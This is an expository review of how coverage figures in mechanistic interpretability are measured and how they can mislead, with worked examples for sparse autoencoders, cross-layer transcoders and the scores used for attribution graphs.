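# Measuring how much of a neural network's behavior a small set of mechanisms accounts for

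## What it means for a few mechanisms to account for a network's behavior

Mechanistic interpretability explains what neural networks do by studying the computations inside them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe the goal as translating those computations into algorithms that people can understand. A modern language model contains billions of learned numbers, too many to examine one by one. Researchers therefore pick out a limited set of mechanisms, which are parts of the computation with a describable role, and report how much of the network's behavior these account for. That share is the explanation's coverage. Researchers usually give it as a percentage, but the same percentage can mean very different things depending on how they measured it.

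*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of why it matters how much of a model has been examined. A team examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no mechanism for deception, but there may be one in the other 70%. The example assumes that the team can measure the share it examined, which is the difficult part.

### What a language model computes

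A language model takes text as input and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each input token into a vector (a list of numbers) and pass the vectors through a stack of layers that update them. The vector at each position, as it is updated from layer to layer, is called the residual stream.

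Each layer has two kinds of component. An attention head carries information between positions. At each position, it computes weights over the tokens so far and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions to the stream. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. The intermediate numbers are the block's neurons. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into probabilities. Training adjusts all these matrices to lower the loss, the model's average error in predicting the next token.

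Heads and MLP blocks only add to the stream, so at any depth it equals the token's initial vector plus everything the components have added so far. Barez and colleagues explain that this sum lets researchers split a computation into contributions from separate components. But each component computes its contribution from the current state of the stream, so removing an early component also changes what the later ones add.

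In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained and decomposed a language model that is tiny by current standards, with four layers, 24 attention heads, 12,288 neurons, a 768-dimensional residual stream and about 67 million parameters.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Many neurons in a neural network are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, so listing what each neuron responds to is not enough to explain the network. The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity that represents one property of the input or output.

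For example, suppose a single number h must carry two features, A and B, each of which is usually zero and otherwise positive. The network can store h = A − B, then recover A as max(h, 0) and B as max(−h, 0). This is exact whenever at most one feature is present. When both are present, they interfere. If A = 0.8 and B = 0.5, then h = 0.3, and the network recovers A as 0.3 and B as 0. But if each feature occurs independently on one input in a hundred, both occur together on only one in ten thousand. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, report that, in general, as two features sharing one dimension become rarer, a nonlinear readout recovers nearly all of their variance, while every linear readout misses at least half.

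*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied superposition in small networks trained on synthetic data, for instance with five features and two dimensions. Five directions cannot all line up with two axes, so each neuron helps represent several features, and its activity becomes ambiguous. But polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a rotation also produces polysemantic neurons, since each feature can have its own dimension, at right angles to the others, without lining up with a neuron.

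### Features, dictionaries and circuits

If features are directions, researchers have to find the directions. Their most common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activity x at one place as a weighted sum:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here the d's are learned directions, the f's are their strengths on the current token, and b is a constant. The directions together form a dictionary, and each entry is called a latent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of this method to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. In that version, training penalizes both the reconstruction error and the total strength of the active latents. The second penalty drives most of the f's to zero on any given token. Many papers, including *Scaling Monosemanticity*, call the latents features, which implies that they match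 something the model uses, but that still has to be shown.

Barez and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computation whose nodes are components or features and whose edges carry information between them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka define it more strictly, as the minimal subgraph responsible for a task. The difference matters for coverage because a subgraph can contribute to a behavior without producing most of it.

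The standard example is the induction circuit, which researchers found in a two-layer model made only of attention heads. Given the sequence A B C A B, the model predicts C. A head in the first layer stores at each position which token came just before, so the position of C records that it follows B. At the second B, a head in the second layer uses this information to attend to C and raise the probability of predicting it.

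Researchers test such an account by ablation. They replace a component's activity with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and measure how the output changes. They ablate the circuit to test whether the behavior depends on it, and ablate everything else to test whether the circuit alone is enough to produce the behavior.

### The hope and the pessimistic alternative

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) notes that the field has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. Researchers rely on working assumptions: features correspond to directions, features and circuits sit in particular parts of the network, each one matters on only a small fraction of inputs, and complex computations combine simpler ones. They hope, on this basis, to describe the network's behavior using far fewer parts than it contains. Single predictions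 become manageable to explain if few parts matter on each input, and these explanations add up to an account of the network's whole behavior if the same parts recur in new combinations.

A network might handle every task in its own way. In that case, as *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) notes, a circuit for every task would be no more interpretable than the full model. Some evidence suggests otherwise. Li and Subramani (2026) found in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* that circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks share most of their parts across tasks. But this holds even for unrelated tasks, so it is unclear how much such a circuit reveals about any one task.

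How much coverage is needed depends on the purpose. Simon and colleagues distinguish an ambitious camp, which wants a full explanatory theory, from a pragmatic one, which mostly wants targeted interventions in particular cases. The pragmatic camp can accept low coverage if the part it needs is covered.

### Three senses of "small"

"Far fewer parts" can mean that few parts are active on any one input, that the total number of parts is small, or that the explanation and whatever it leaves unexplained can together be described in few bits. In practice, an explanation can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others.

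Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, but the dictionaries contained far more. In the largest, 65% of latents never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, which still leaves about 12 million for a single layer, and they still regard their set of features as incomplete.

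Bushnaq and colleagues split the weight matrices of their small model, except those at its input and output, into simple parts that each consist of two vectors. Just under 10,000 parts are in use, and about 205 of them are active at each position. The two vectors of a part together contain between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, so writing out all the parts in use takes roughly 15 to 38 million numbers, compared with about 28 million in the original matrices. The full set of parts is therefore about as large as the matrices it explains, but each input requires only a small fraction of it.

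Extreme cases show how a set of parts can be small in one respect and large in another. One could invent a separate part for each input in the dataset that reproduces the network's output on that input and is inactive on all others. Bushnaq and colleagues call this a giant lookup table. It fits the data perfectly with only one active part per input, but its catalogue is as long as the dataset, and it can be built without looking inside the network. One could also treat the entire network as a single part. The catalogue then has one entry, which every input uses, but describing that entry means describing the whole network. Or one could take the 768 coordinates of the residual stream as the parts. This catalogue is short and reproduces the stream exactly, but nearly every entry is in use on every token.

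Researchers who decompose weights have tried to build these distinctions into their definitions. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) defines a network's mechanisms as the components that minimize the total description length of its behavior per data point. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) requires as few components as possible on any input (minimality), as little computational machinery as possible in each component (simplicity), and components that add up to the original weights. The lookup table can still meet these requirements if its inventor adds an unused component that makes the sum match the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also require that researchers be able to ablate any subset of the components an input does not need without changing the output. They concede that a short list of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of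 the computation, and that no principled general measure of a component's simplicity exists yet.

### Four choices behind a coverage figure

A small explanation is useful only if it covers enough of the network's behavior, and measured coverage depends on four choices. Researchers choose a measure (such as accuracy, loss or agreement with the full model), the baseline that counts as zero coverage, and the inputs. They also choose whether to leave on the parts outside the explanation, set them to zero, or give them some other value.

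An invented example shows how much the first three can change the result. A model answers 100 two-choice prompts and gets 90 right. A simplified account of the model gets 71 of those 90 right, along with all 10 that the model gets wrong, for a total of 81.

| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Relative accuracy | 81 / 90 | 90% |
| Relative accuracy above chance | (81 − 50) / (90 − 50) | 77.5% |
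| Agreement with the model | 71 / 100 | 71% |
| Agreement on the model's errors | 0 / 10 | 0% |

Subtracting chance changes the baseline, because random guessing would get about 50 right. Counting agreement changes the measure, and looking only at the errors changes the inputs. Both accuracy scores count in the account's favor the 10 prompts on which it behaves least like the model. Accuracies of 90% and 81% are compatible with any agreement from 71% to 91%, and this account has the lowest possible, 71%. A system with the same accuracy as the account, but whose mistakes were independent of the model's, would agree with the model about 75% of the time. The 90% figure gives no information about when the model fails.

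The fourth choice, how to treat the left-out parts, can matter even more. Bushnaq and colleagues scored a single decomposition under several treatments. Each score is the percentage of its training compute that the original model had used when it reached the same loss, so 10% means "as good as the model was a tenth of the way through training". With every part in the catalogue switched on, the score was 82%. When the researchers turned parts down at random, within limits set by each part's estimated importance on the input, it fell to 27%. When they kept every part with any estimated importance and switched off the rest, it was 12%, and with a stricter cutoff it was 8%. The losses behind these scores run only from 2.72 to 3.02, against 2.71 for the original model, so someone who saw only the losses might conclude that the treatment hardly mattered.

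Some settings of the unneeded parts do more damage than random ones. The same team searched for the most damaging settings and measured how far the output probabilities moved from the original ones, on a scale where zero means identical. The distance was 0.8 after 20 steps of search and 25 after 160 steps.

### Completeness, behavioral coverage and unexplained variance

In their review of the field, Barez and colleagues propose common definitions. They define completeness as how much of the model's behavior the identified components or mechanisms explain, and they offer three ways to measure it. One is loss recovery, which compares deleting a layer's activity with replacing it with a reconstruction, and measures how much of the increase in loss from deletion the reconstruction avoids.

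The second, behavioral coverage, works by removal. For each prompt, researchers ablate the identified components and record how much a performance score changes. A prompt counts as covered if the change, in either direction, reaches a threshold τ. Behavioral coverage is the fraction of prompts covered:

coverage = share of prompts x with |s(x)| ≥ τ

where s(x) is the change on prompt x. This captures how widely the components matter, which is a different thing from how much of the behavior they produce. If ablating a circuit lowers the probability of the right answer by 0.05 on every prompt, its coverage is 100% at a threshold of 0.05 and 0% at a threshold of 0.06, and in neither case does the figure reveal where the rest of the probability comes from. The review acknowledges that thresholds of this kind may lack theoretical grounding.

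Unexplained variance applies to methods that rebuild a layer's activity, such as SAEs. It divides the average squared error of the reconstruction by the average squared distance of the activity from its own mean:

unexplained variance = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² / average of ‖h − h̄‖²

where h is the original activity, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the mean over the prompts. Guessing the mean every time gives 1, and a perfect reconstruction gives 0. Explained variance is one minus this number, so the figure of at least 65% that Templeton and colleagues report for their dictionaries leaves up to 35% of the variation in that one layer unexplained. The measure weighs every direction of activity by its size, whatever its effect on the output. A reconstruction can therefore score well and still lose a faint direction on which the model's answer depends.

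## Replacing one layer's activity with a dictionary of features

Explained variance measures how closely a reconstruction matches the original activity. Researchers can also replace the activity with its reconstruction in the running model and measure how well the model still predicts text. Most coverage figures for sparse autoencoders come from one of these two tests, but a dictionary can score above 95% on either and still miss a lot.

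### Training and inserting the dictionary

An SAE consists of an encoder, which turns a layer's activity x into latent strengths f, and a decoder, which turns the strengths into an approximation x̂. In the basic version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the two steps are

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are constant vectors, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary. Training adjusts all four to minimize

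‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity term, and researchers choose its weight λ. Without the sparsity term, an SAE with a large dictionary could reconstruct x perfectly by using a large share of the entries on every token, and its latents would be no easier to interpret than x.

The sparsity term also weakens the latents that should be active, so the reconstruction comes out too small. Gao and colleagues avoid this with a rule called TopK, which keeps the k largest strengths on each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes the number of active latents, so training only has to reduce the reconstruction error. Another common rule, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own threshold and sets any strength below that threshold to zero. The sparsity term then counts the active latents, regardless of their strength.

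To test the SAE, researchers run the model on text that the SAE has not seen. At the chosen layer, they replace x with x̂ at every position, then run the later layers on the result. If x is the residual stream, the later layers have no other source of information about the text, so they lose whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

### Loss recovered and its baseline

One standard score is explained variance, which is one minus the unexplained variance defined earlier. The other is

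loss recovered = 1 − (L_SAE − L_model) / (L_zero − L_model)

where L_model is the loss of the original model, L_SAE its loss with the reconstruction inserted, and L_zero its loss when the layer's activity is set to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 100% on both. *Aligned Training* (2026), a recent paper on SAE training methods, still evaluates reconstructions with this pair of scores and the same zero baseline.

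Suppose the original model has a loss of 2, the model with the SAE a loss of 3, and the model with the layer zeroed a loss of 13. Loss recovered is then 1 − 1/11, or about 91%. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 means a typical probability of 14%, a loss of 3 means 5%, and a loss of 13 means about two in a million. Guessing at random among 100,000 equally likely tokens would give a loss of 11.5, so zeroing the layer makes the model worse than random guessing, and almost any reconstruction scores well against that baseline. With a baseline loss of 5, the same SAE would score 67%.

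### What 98.2% meant for GPT-4

In the clearest published case, from 2024, Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the residual stream of OpenAI's GPT-4, five-sixths of the way through the network, using 40 billion tokens. Only 7% of its latents were dead (never firing on ten million tokens), a much smaller share than in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Loss recovered was 98.2%, but Gao and colleagues mention this only in a footnote because they think even very poor reconstructions score well against the zero baseline.

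The preferred measure in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" is based on the compute needed to train a model whose loss equals L_SAE, the loss with the sparse autoencoder (SAE) inserted. Researchers find this amount on a scaling curve, which shows how loss falls as training compute increases, and divide it by the compute used to train the original model. For GPT-4 with the SAE inserted, the result was 10%.

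Both figures can be right. Suppose, for example, that zeroing the layer raises the loss by 11, as above, and that every tenfold cut in training compute raises it by 0.2.

| Rise in loss from inserting the SAE | Loss recovered | Compute-equivalent score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.1% | 32% |
| 0.2 | 98.2% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 96.4% | 1% |
| 1.0 | 90.9% | 0.001% |

The last row is an exaggeration, because on real curves a tenfold cut in compute raises loss more at the low end than at the high end. Still, a difference of a few points in loss recovered can correspond to a factor of ten or more in compute.

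The argument for the compute scale is that equal drops in loss can require very different amounts of training. Getting from 5.0 to 4.5 takes little training, while getting from 2.0 to 1.5 can take an enormous amount. If the later gains come from many mechanisms that each help on a few tokens, an SAE could miss most of a model's features and still raise the loss by only a fraction of a unit, so loss recovered would hardly drop. Loss recovered also can't be converted into a more informative measure unless a paper reports both the original loss and the baseline loss, which not every paper does. Bushnaq and colleagues scored their weight decomposition on the compute scale.

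The conversion is often impractical, though, because it requires a scaling curve for the model, which researchers outside the company that trained it seldom have. Many therefore report the rise in loss without converting it. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report this rise and the unexplained variance for the SAEs that Google released for its Gemma 3 models. They note that the field has not agreed on a reliable measure of SAE quality.

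An SAE can also be useful despite a low compute-equivalent score. Someone who wants to find and adjust one feature needs the dictionary to contain that feature, whatever the average loss. The comparison with a less-trained model also holds only for average loss, and the model running with the SAE could fail on quite different tokens from the less-trained one. Still, 10% is a fairer summary than 98.2% of how much of the model's performance the SAE preserves.

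### When one direction holds most of the variance

Explained variance can mislead in a similar way. In many language models, a few coordinates take on enormous values at a few positions, often at the first token of a text. Researchers call these massive activations, and they create a single direction along which the activity varies far more than along any other. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that this direction held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of ten models. An SAE that rebuilds it well earns nearly all the available credit. If w is the direction's share of the variance,

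total unexplained = w × (unexplained along the direction) + (1 − w) × (unexplained elsewhere)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dominant direction's share of the total variance, w, was 99.89%, and the SAEs rebuilt that direction almost perfectly. They left 33% of the remaining variance unexplained, but that remainder was only 0.11% of the total, so the reported score was 99.96%.

Delisle and Tan then removed the dominant direction before training and added its exact value back afterwards. The unexplained share of the remaining variance fell from 33% to 22%, and the rise in loss from inserting the SAE fell from 0.115 to 0.065. Total explained variance rose by about 0.01 percentage points.

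Even without a dominant direction, SAEs with the same explained variance can raise the model's loss by different amounts. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Alibaba's Qwen3 models. Doubling the number of active latents from 80 to 160 barely changed explained variance, but it generally brought the loss closer to the original. McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream raised the loss more than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, although unexplained variance was similar for all three. He, Wang and colleagues instead found the worst losses for attention outputs. The two teams used different models and read the attention output at different points, one before and one after the matrix that mixes the heads, which may explain the disagreement. The two scores do move together when only the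 width of the dictionary changes. With the number of active latents fixed, Gao and colleagues found a clean power law between reconstruction error and the rise in loss.

### Recent scores

Loss recovered has little room left to improve. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 98.9% for an SAE on Qwen3-8B with about 64,000 latents, about 87 of them active per token. That SAE was trained on 500 million tokens, and a version trained on only 5 million scored 98.4%. The extra data therefore reduced the unrecovered loss by almost a third, from 1.6% to 1.1%. However, the SAE trained on more data did worse on a test of whether specific latents activate in place of a more general one that should cover the same cases.

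*ScopeSAE* (2026) reports a score above 100%. With 64 active latents, inserting its reconstruction lowered the loss by 0.20, while two competing methods raised it by about 0.1. The paper presents this as a success, and the model does predict better, but the score is awkward as a measure of coverage. A reconstruction that preserved the model's behavior would leave the loss unchanged, so the lower loss shows that the model now behaves differently. Loss recovered measures how well the altered model performs, so it can rise when the reconstruction changes the model's behavior.

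Delisle and Tan measured the explained variance of several sets of released dictionaries on the same collection of Wikipedia articles, with and without the dominant direction. The ranges below cover different layers, dictionary sizes and numbers of active latents, so they can't be used to rank the methods.

| Model and year of the dictionaries | Explained variance | Outside the dominant direction |
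|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2024) | 82–85% | 82–85% |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B (2024) | 71–88% | 61–87% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 58–68% | 56–68% |
| Gemma 3 1B (2025) | 74–95% | 64–89% |
| Qwen3-8B (2026), extreme tokens excluded | 67–79% | 66–79% |

The best result, for an early layer of Gemma 3 1B, came from a dictionary of about 65,000 latents with 57 active per token. It explained 95% of the variance overall and 89% of the variance outside the dominant direction.

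The exclusion in the last row matters a great deal. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers every layer of seven models, left out extremely large activity during training to keep the training stable. When Delisle and Tan tested one of its dictionaries on all tokens at an early layer, the reconstruction was slightly worse than guessing the average every time. After they dropped the most extreme 0.8% of tokens, the same dictionary explained 76% of the variance. Both figures are correct, but a reader who saw only one could not estimate the other well.

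### Why more latents may not be enough

An obvious response to low coverage is to train a larger dictionary. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the unexplained variance in terms of the number of latents n and the number active per token k:

unexplained ≈ exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The size of the dictionary appears only in the first part, which shrinks toward zero as n grows. The second part is a floor. With 32 active latents, the formula simplifies to

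unexplained ≈ 1.49 / n^0.163 + 0.20

With 32 active latents, the formula gives 36% of the variance unexplained for a million latents and 30% for 16 million. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggested that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might need billions or trillions of features. If the formula held that far beyond the sizes Gao and colleagues tested, a billion latents would leave 25% unexplained and a trillion would leave 22%. Allowing 128 active latents lowers the floor only to 18%.

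Gao and colleagues did not expect a floor. They suggest that part of the activity may have a structure that sparse dictionaries represent poorly, or may have no structure, like random noise.

The floor describes what their training method achieved, and it cannot hold however wide the dictionary gets. An infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could contain a separate direction for every possible activity vector and reconstruct each one perfectly. As Gao and colleagues point out, such a dictionary would reveal nothing about how the activity is organized. It would be the giant lookup table again, in the form of an SAE. A better reconstruction from a wider dictionary is therefore weak evidence of a better explanation, since picking one entry from a larger dictionary already conveys more information about x.

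### What the dictionary leaves out

The error vector, x − x̂, is the part of the activity that an SAE fails to rebuild. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether this error has any structure. They fitted a linear function to predict the error from x, using SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. If the dictionary lacks a feature that the model stores as a direction, that direction will appear in the error, and a linear function of x can largely recover it. Random noise would be much harder to predict this way.

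A linear function of x could predict about half of the error vector, although the figure ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The size of the error was easier to predict, with a linear function of x explaining between 70% and 95% of its variation. Large SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as small ones.

Engels and colleagues then added the linear prediction to the SAE's reconstruction and measured the remaining error. In the middle layers they studied most closely, this nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as dictionaries grew, as long as the number of active latents stayed the same. Larger dictionaries mainly reduced the linear part of the error, which fits the floor that Gao and colleagues found. In some other layers, the nonlinear error shrank slightly.

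New SAEs trained on the remainder left 59% of its variance unexplained, against 54% for SAEs trained on the linear part, and their latents were somewhat harder to interpret. The difference is real but small, so the remainder may still contain some ordinary features. The remainder also affects the model's predictions, since each part of the error accounted for the rise in loss roughly in proportion to its size. A slower and more thorough search for the right latents on each token cut the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the remainder almost unchanged, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause of the remainder.

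The linear function predicts the error but doesn't explain it. It uses every dimension of x at once, and adding it to an SAE would raise explained variance without providing any feature that anyone could name. For this reason, researchers who trace circuits through SAEs often keep the error as a separate "error node".

### Dictionaries for a single domain

Some of the missing directions are probably features too rare to be included in a general dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, but the 34-million-latent dictionary that Templeton and colleagues trained on it had features for only about 60% of them. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) devoted whole dictionaries to a single subject, medicine. They trained SAEs on layer 20 of two Gemma 2 models using about 195,000 medical questions and answers (about 50 million tokens) and compared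 them with Google's general-purpose dictionaries for the same models.

The medical SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance at every level of sparsity and recovered more of the loss. Their errors were smaller and less linearly predictable, as expected if the dictionary had filled in missing directions. Their latents were also more specific. One responded to infectious mononucleosis and another to the sense of taste, whereas the general dictionary had latents for words such as "often" and "overall".

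O'Neill and colleagues' results do not fully support their conclusion that an SAE of reasonable size can learn all the features a domain requires, because a nonlinear remainder persisted and they tested only one layer. About 183,000 of the items come from one collection of medical entrance exam questions, and all the items share a format, so part of the gain may come from the format rather than the medical content. The higher coverage applies to text of this kind, and a dictionary trained this way could do worse than a general one on other text.

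## Replacing the MLP layers and tracing paths through features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes the activity at one place in a model, but not how the model produced it. To follow a computation from prompt to answer, researchers use transcoders, sparse networks that take the input of an MLP block and predict its output. Like an SAE, a transcoder has a large dictionary of latents, but it can replace the block. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with SAEs in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

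In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replaced all of a model's MLP blocks together and used the substitute to graph the steps from one prompt to one output token. They scored how much of the graph consists of latents and how much is unexplained error.

### Cross-layer transcoders

An ordinary transcoder writes only to the output of its own layer. Models often strengthen the same signal over many layers, and a set of per-layer transcoders then needs a separate latent for it at each one. In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), a latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the stream at layer ℓ, the latent strengths there are

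a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

and the reconstructed MLP output adds up contributions from every layer so far:

ŷ_ℓ = D₁→ℓ a₁ + D₂→ℓ a₂ + … + Dℓ→ℓ a_ℓ

The E's and D's are learned matrices. Training minimizes the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest CLT for a small 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, about 88 of them active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of 11.5%. The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million latents, 235 of them active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

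Some layers are much harder to imitate than others. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B with 360 active latents per token across 36 layers. With ten active latents in every layer, unexplained variance ranged from 5–12% in the first few layers to over 40% in layers 15 to 19. Letting the number vary by layer, within the same total of 360, lowered average unexplained variance only from 27.6% to 27.1%. These figures exclude tokens with extreme activity.

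### Running the model on the substitute

Ameisen and colleagues then ran the 18-layer model with the CLT's reconstruction in place of every MLP output and attention computed as usual. They call this the replacement model. This is a hard test because an error in an early layer changes the residual stream that all later latents take as input, and the CLT was not trained on such altered streams.

With the largest CLT, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of prompts. The prompts were random pieces of text for which the original model predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% probability, which excluded the easy tokens. Per-layer transcoders matched less often. Unlike loss recovered, this score does not depend on a baseline, but it depends heavily on the prompts. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*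 reports 59% for a CLT on GPT-2 small. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, using per-layer transcoders on prompts from the paper's own memory tasks. This much higher figure is not evidence that the transcoders are better, because narrow tasks with predictable answers are easier to match than random text.

### Error nodes and the attribution graph

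The substitute disagrees with the model half the time, so it is a poor guide to any particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record the difference between each MLP output and its reconstruction, and add these differences back as constants. They also hold the attention weights and normalization factors at their values from that run.

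The local replacement model reproduces the original model's output on that prompt exactly. It would do so even with a useless transcoder, because the constants would correct all of the transcoder's errors. Matching the output therefore no longer measures coverage, which has to be judged by how much of the computation passes through the constants.

When attention and normalization are held constant, the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. The attribution graph shows these sums. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active latents, the errors at each layer and position, and the most likely next tokens. Each edge gives the size of one node's contribution to another. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph accounts for them.

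One of the prompts is "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". In the graph, latents for the word "Digital" feed latents that promote a D, and latents for "Analytics" and "Group" feed latents that promote an A and a G. All of these letter latents feed latents that promote "DAG" as a whole. When the researchers suppressed the latents for "Digital" or "Analytics" in the original model, the latents that promote "DA" weakened, as expected from the graph.

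### Completeness and replacement

Both of the graph's scores come from one matrix. Take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total of all edges entering the same node, so that each node's inputs add up to 1. Let A[t, s] be the resulting share of node t's input that comes directly from node s. Multiplying A by itself gives the influence along two-step paths, a third factor gives three-step paths, and so on. The total influence along all paths is

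B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends because edges only run forward through the model.

Anyone who traces the edges back from the output must eventually arrive at a token of the prompt or at an error node, because only these have no inputs. Since each node's inputs add up to 1, the influence of all tokens and all errors on the output also adds up to 1. The replacement score is the tokens' part of it:

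replacement = sum of B[output, token] over all tokens in the prompt

A path that starts at an error contributes nothing, however many good latents it passes through afterwards. The graph completeness score is more lenient and gives partial credit at every node. Let e_t be the share of node t's input that comes from errors, and let w_t be the node's influence on the output, with a weight of 1 for the output itself. Then

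completeness = 1 − (sum of w_t e_t) / (sum of w_t)

where both sums run over the output and the latents. The upper sum is the total influence of errors, which is 1 − replacement. The lower sum is the average number of steps it takes to trace a path back from the output to its start. The two scores are therefore linked:

completeness = 1 − (1 − replacement) / (average path length)

Suppose every node in a chain gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from errors. Completeness is 0.80 however long the chain is. Replacement is 0.64 for a chain of two steps, 0.51 for three and 0.21 for seven.

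Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for a prompt from a patent document, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone":

| Substitute (10 million latents) | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

By the formula above, these scores imply average paths of about two steps for the CLT and about three for the per-layer transcoders. Errors supply nearly the same share of the input in both graphs, 20% and 22%, so the CLT's much higher replacement score comes mostly from its shorter paths. Paths were also shorter with the CLT on an analogy about capital cities, averaging 2.3 steps compared with 3.7 without the CLT. Over 260 prompts, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the average scores more than any other change.

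### Pruning

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. To make it readable, Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones until these hold a chosen share of the total, 80% by default. They then thin out the edges in a similar way. Whatever they remove counts as error from then on, so the scores fall. On another acronym prompt, the trade looked like this:

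| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The diagrams in papers are smaller still, because researchers merge similar latents by hand and show only the groups they find interesting. Ameisen and colleagues give no score for these diagrams because the diagrams leave out dull but necessary parts, such as latents that detect that the prompt is a math problem. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) scores its simplified graphs but counts only the grouped latents as explained, so its "completeness" and "replacement" scores are stricter than the original scores of the same names.

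Later work has reported higher values. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training CLTs, reaches about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, although its CLTs explain only 70–80% of the variance. Such values are hard to compare across papers. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026), which applies the same scores to graphs built from SAEs, both scores rose as conversations got longer. The dictionary with the best scores in that paper had a slightly higher reconstruction error than another dictionary (0.167 against 0.162). Zhuo and colleagues, by contrast, found that their better reconstructions came with higher graph scores.

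A high score also does not guarantee that anyone learns much from the graph. In a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic team estimated that its graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

### What the graph leaves out

One reason is that the graphs treat attention as given. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows strong edges from the first "Sally" to the answer, so the model evidently copied the name. The graph doesn't show why the model attended to that token, which is the interesting part. Similarly, when Haiku chooses among 1776, 1945 and 1865 as the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options but omits the step in which the model identified 1945 as correct.

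Neither score reflects this gap. An edge that runs directly from a token to the output contains no error, so it counts as fully explained. A graph could therefore score close to 1 on a prompt where all the important computation happens in attention.

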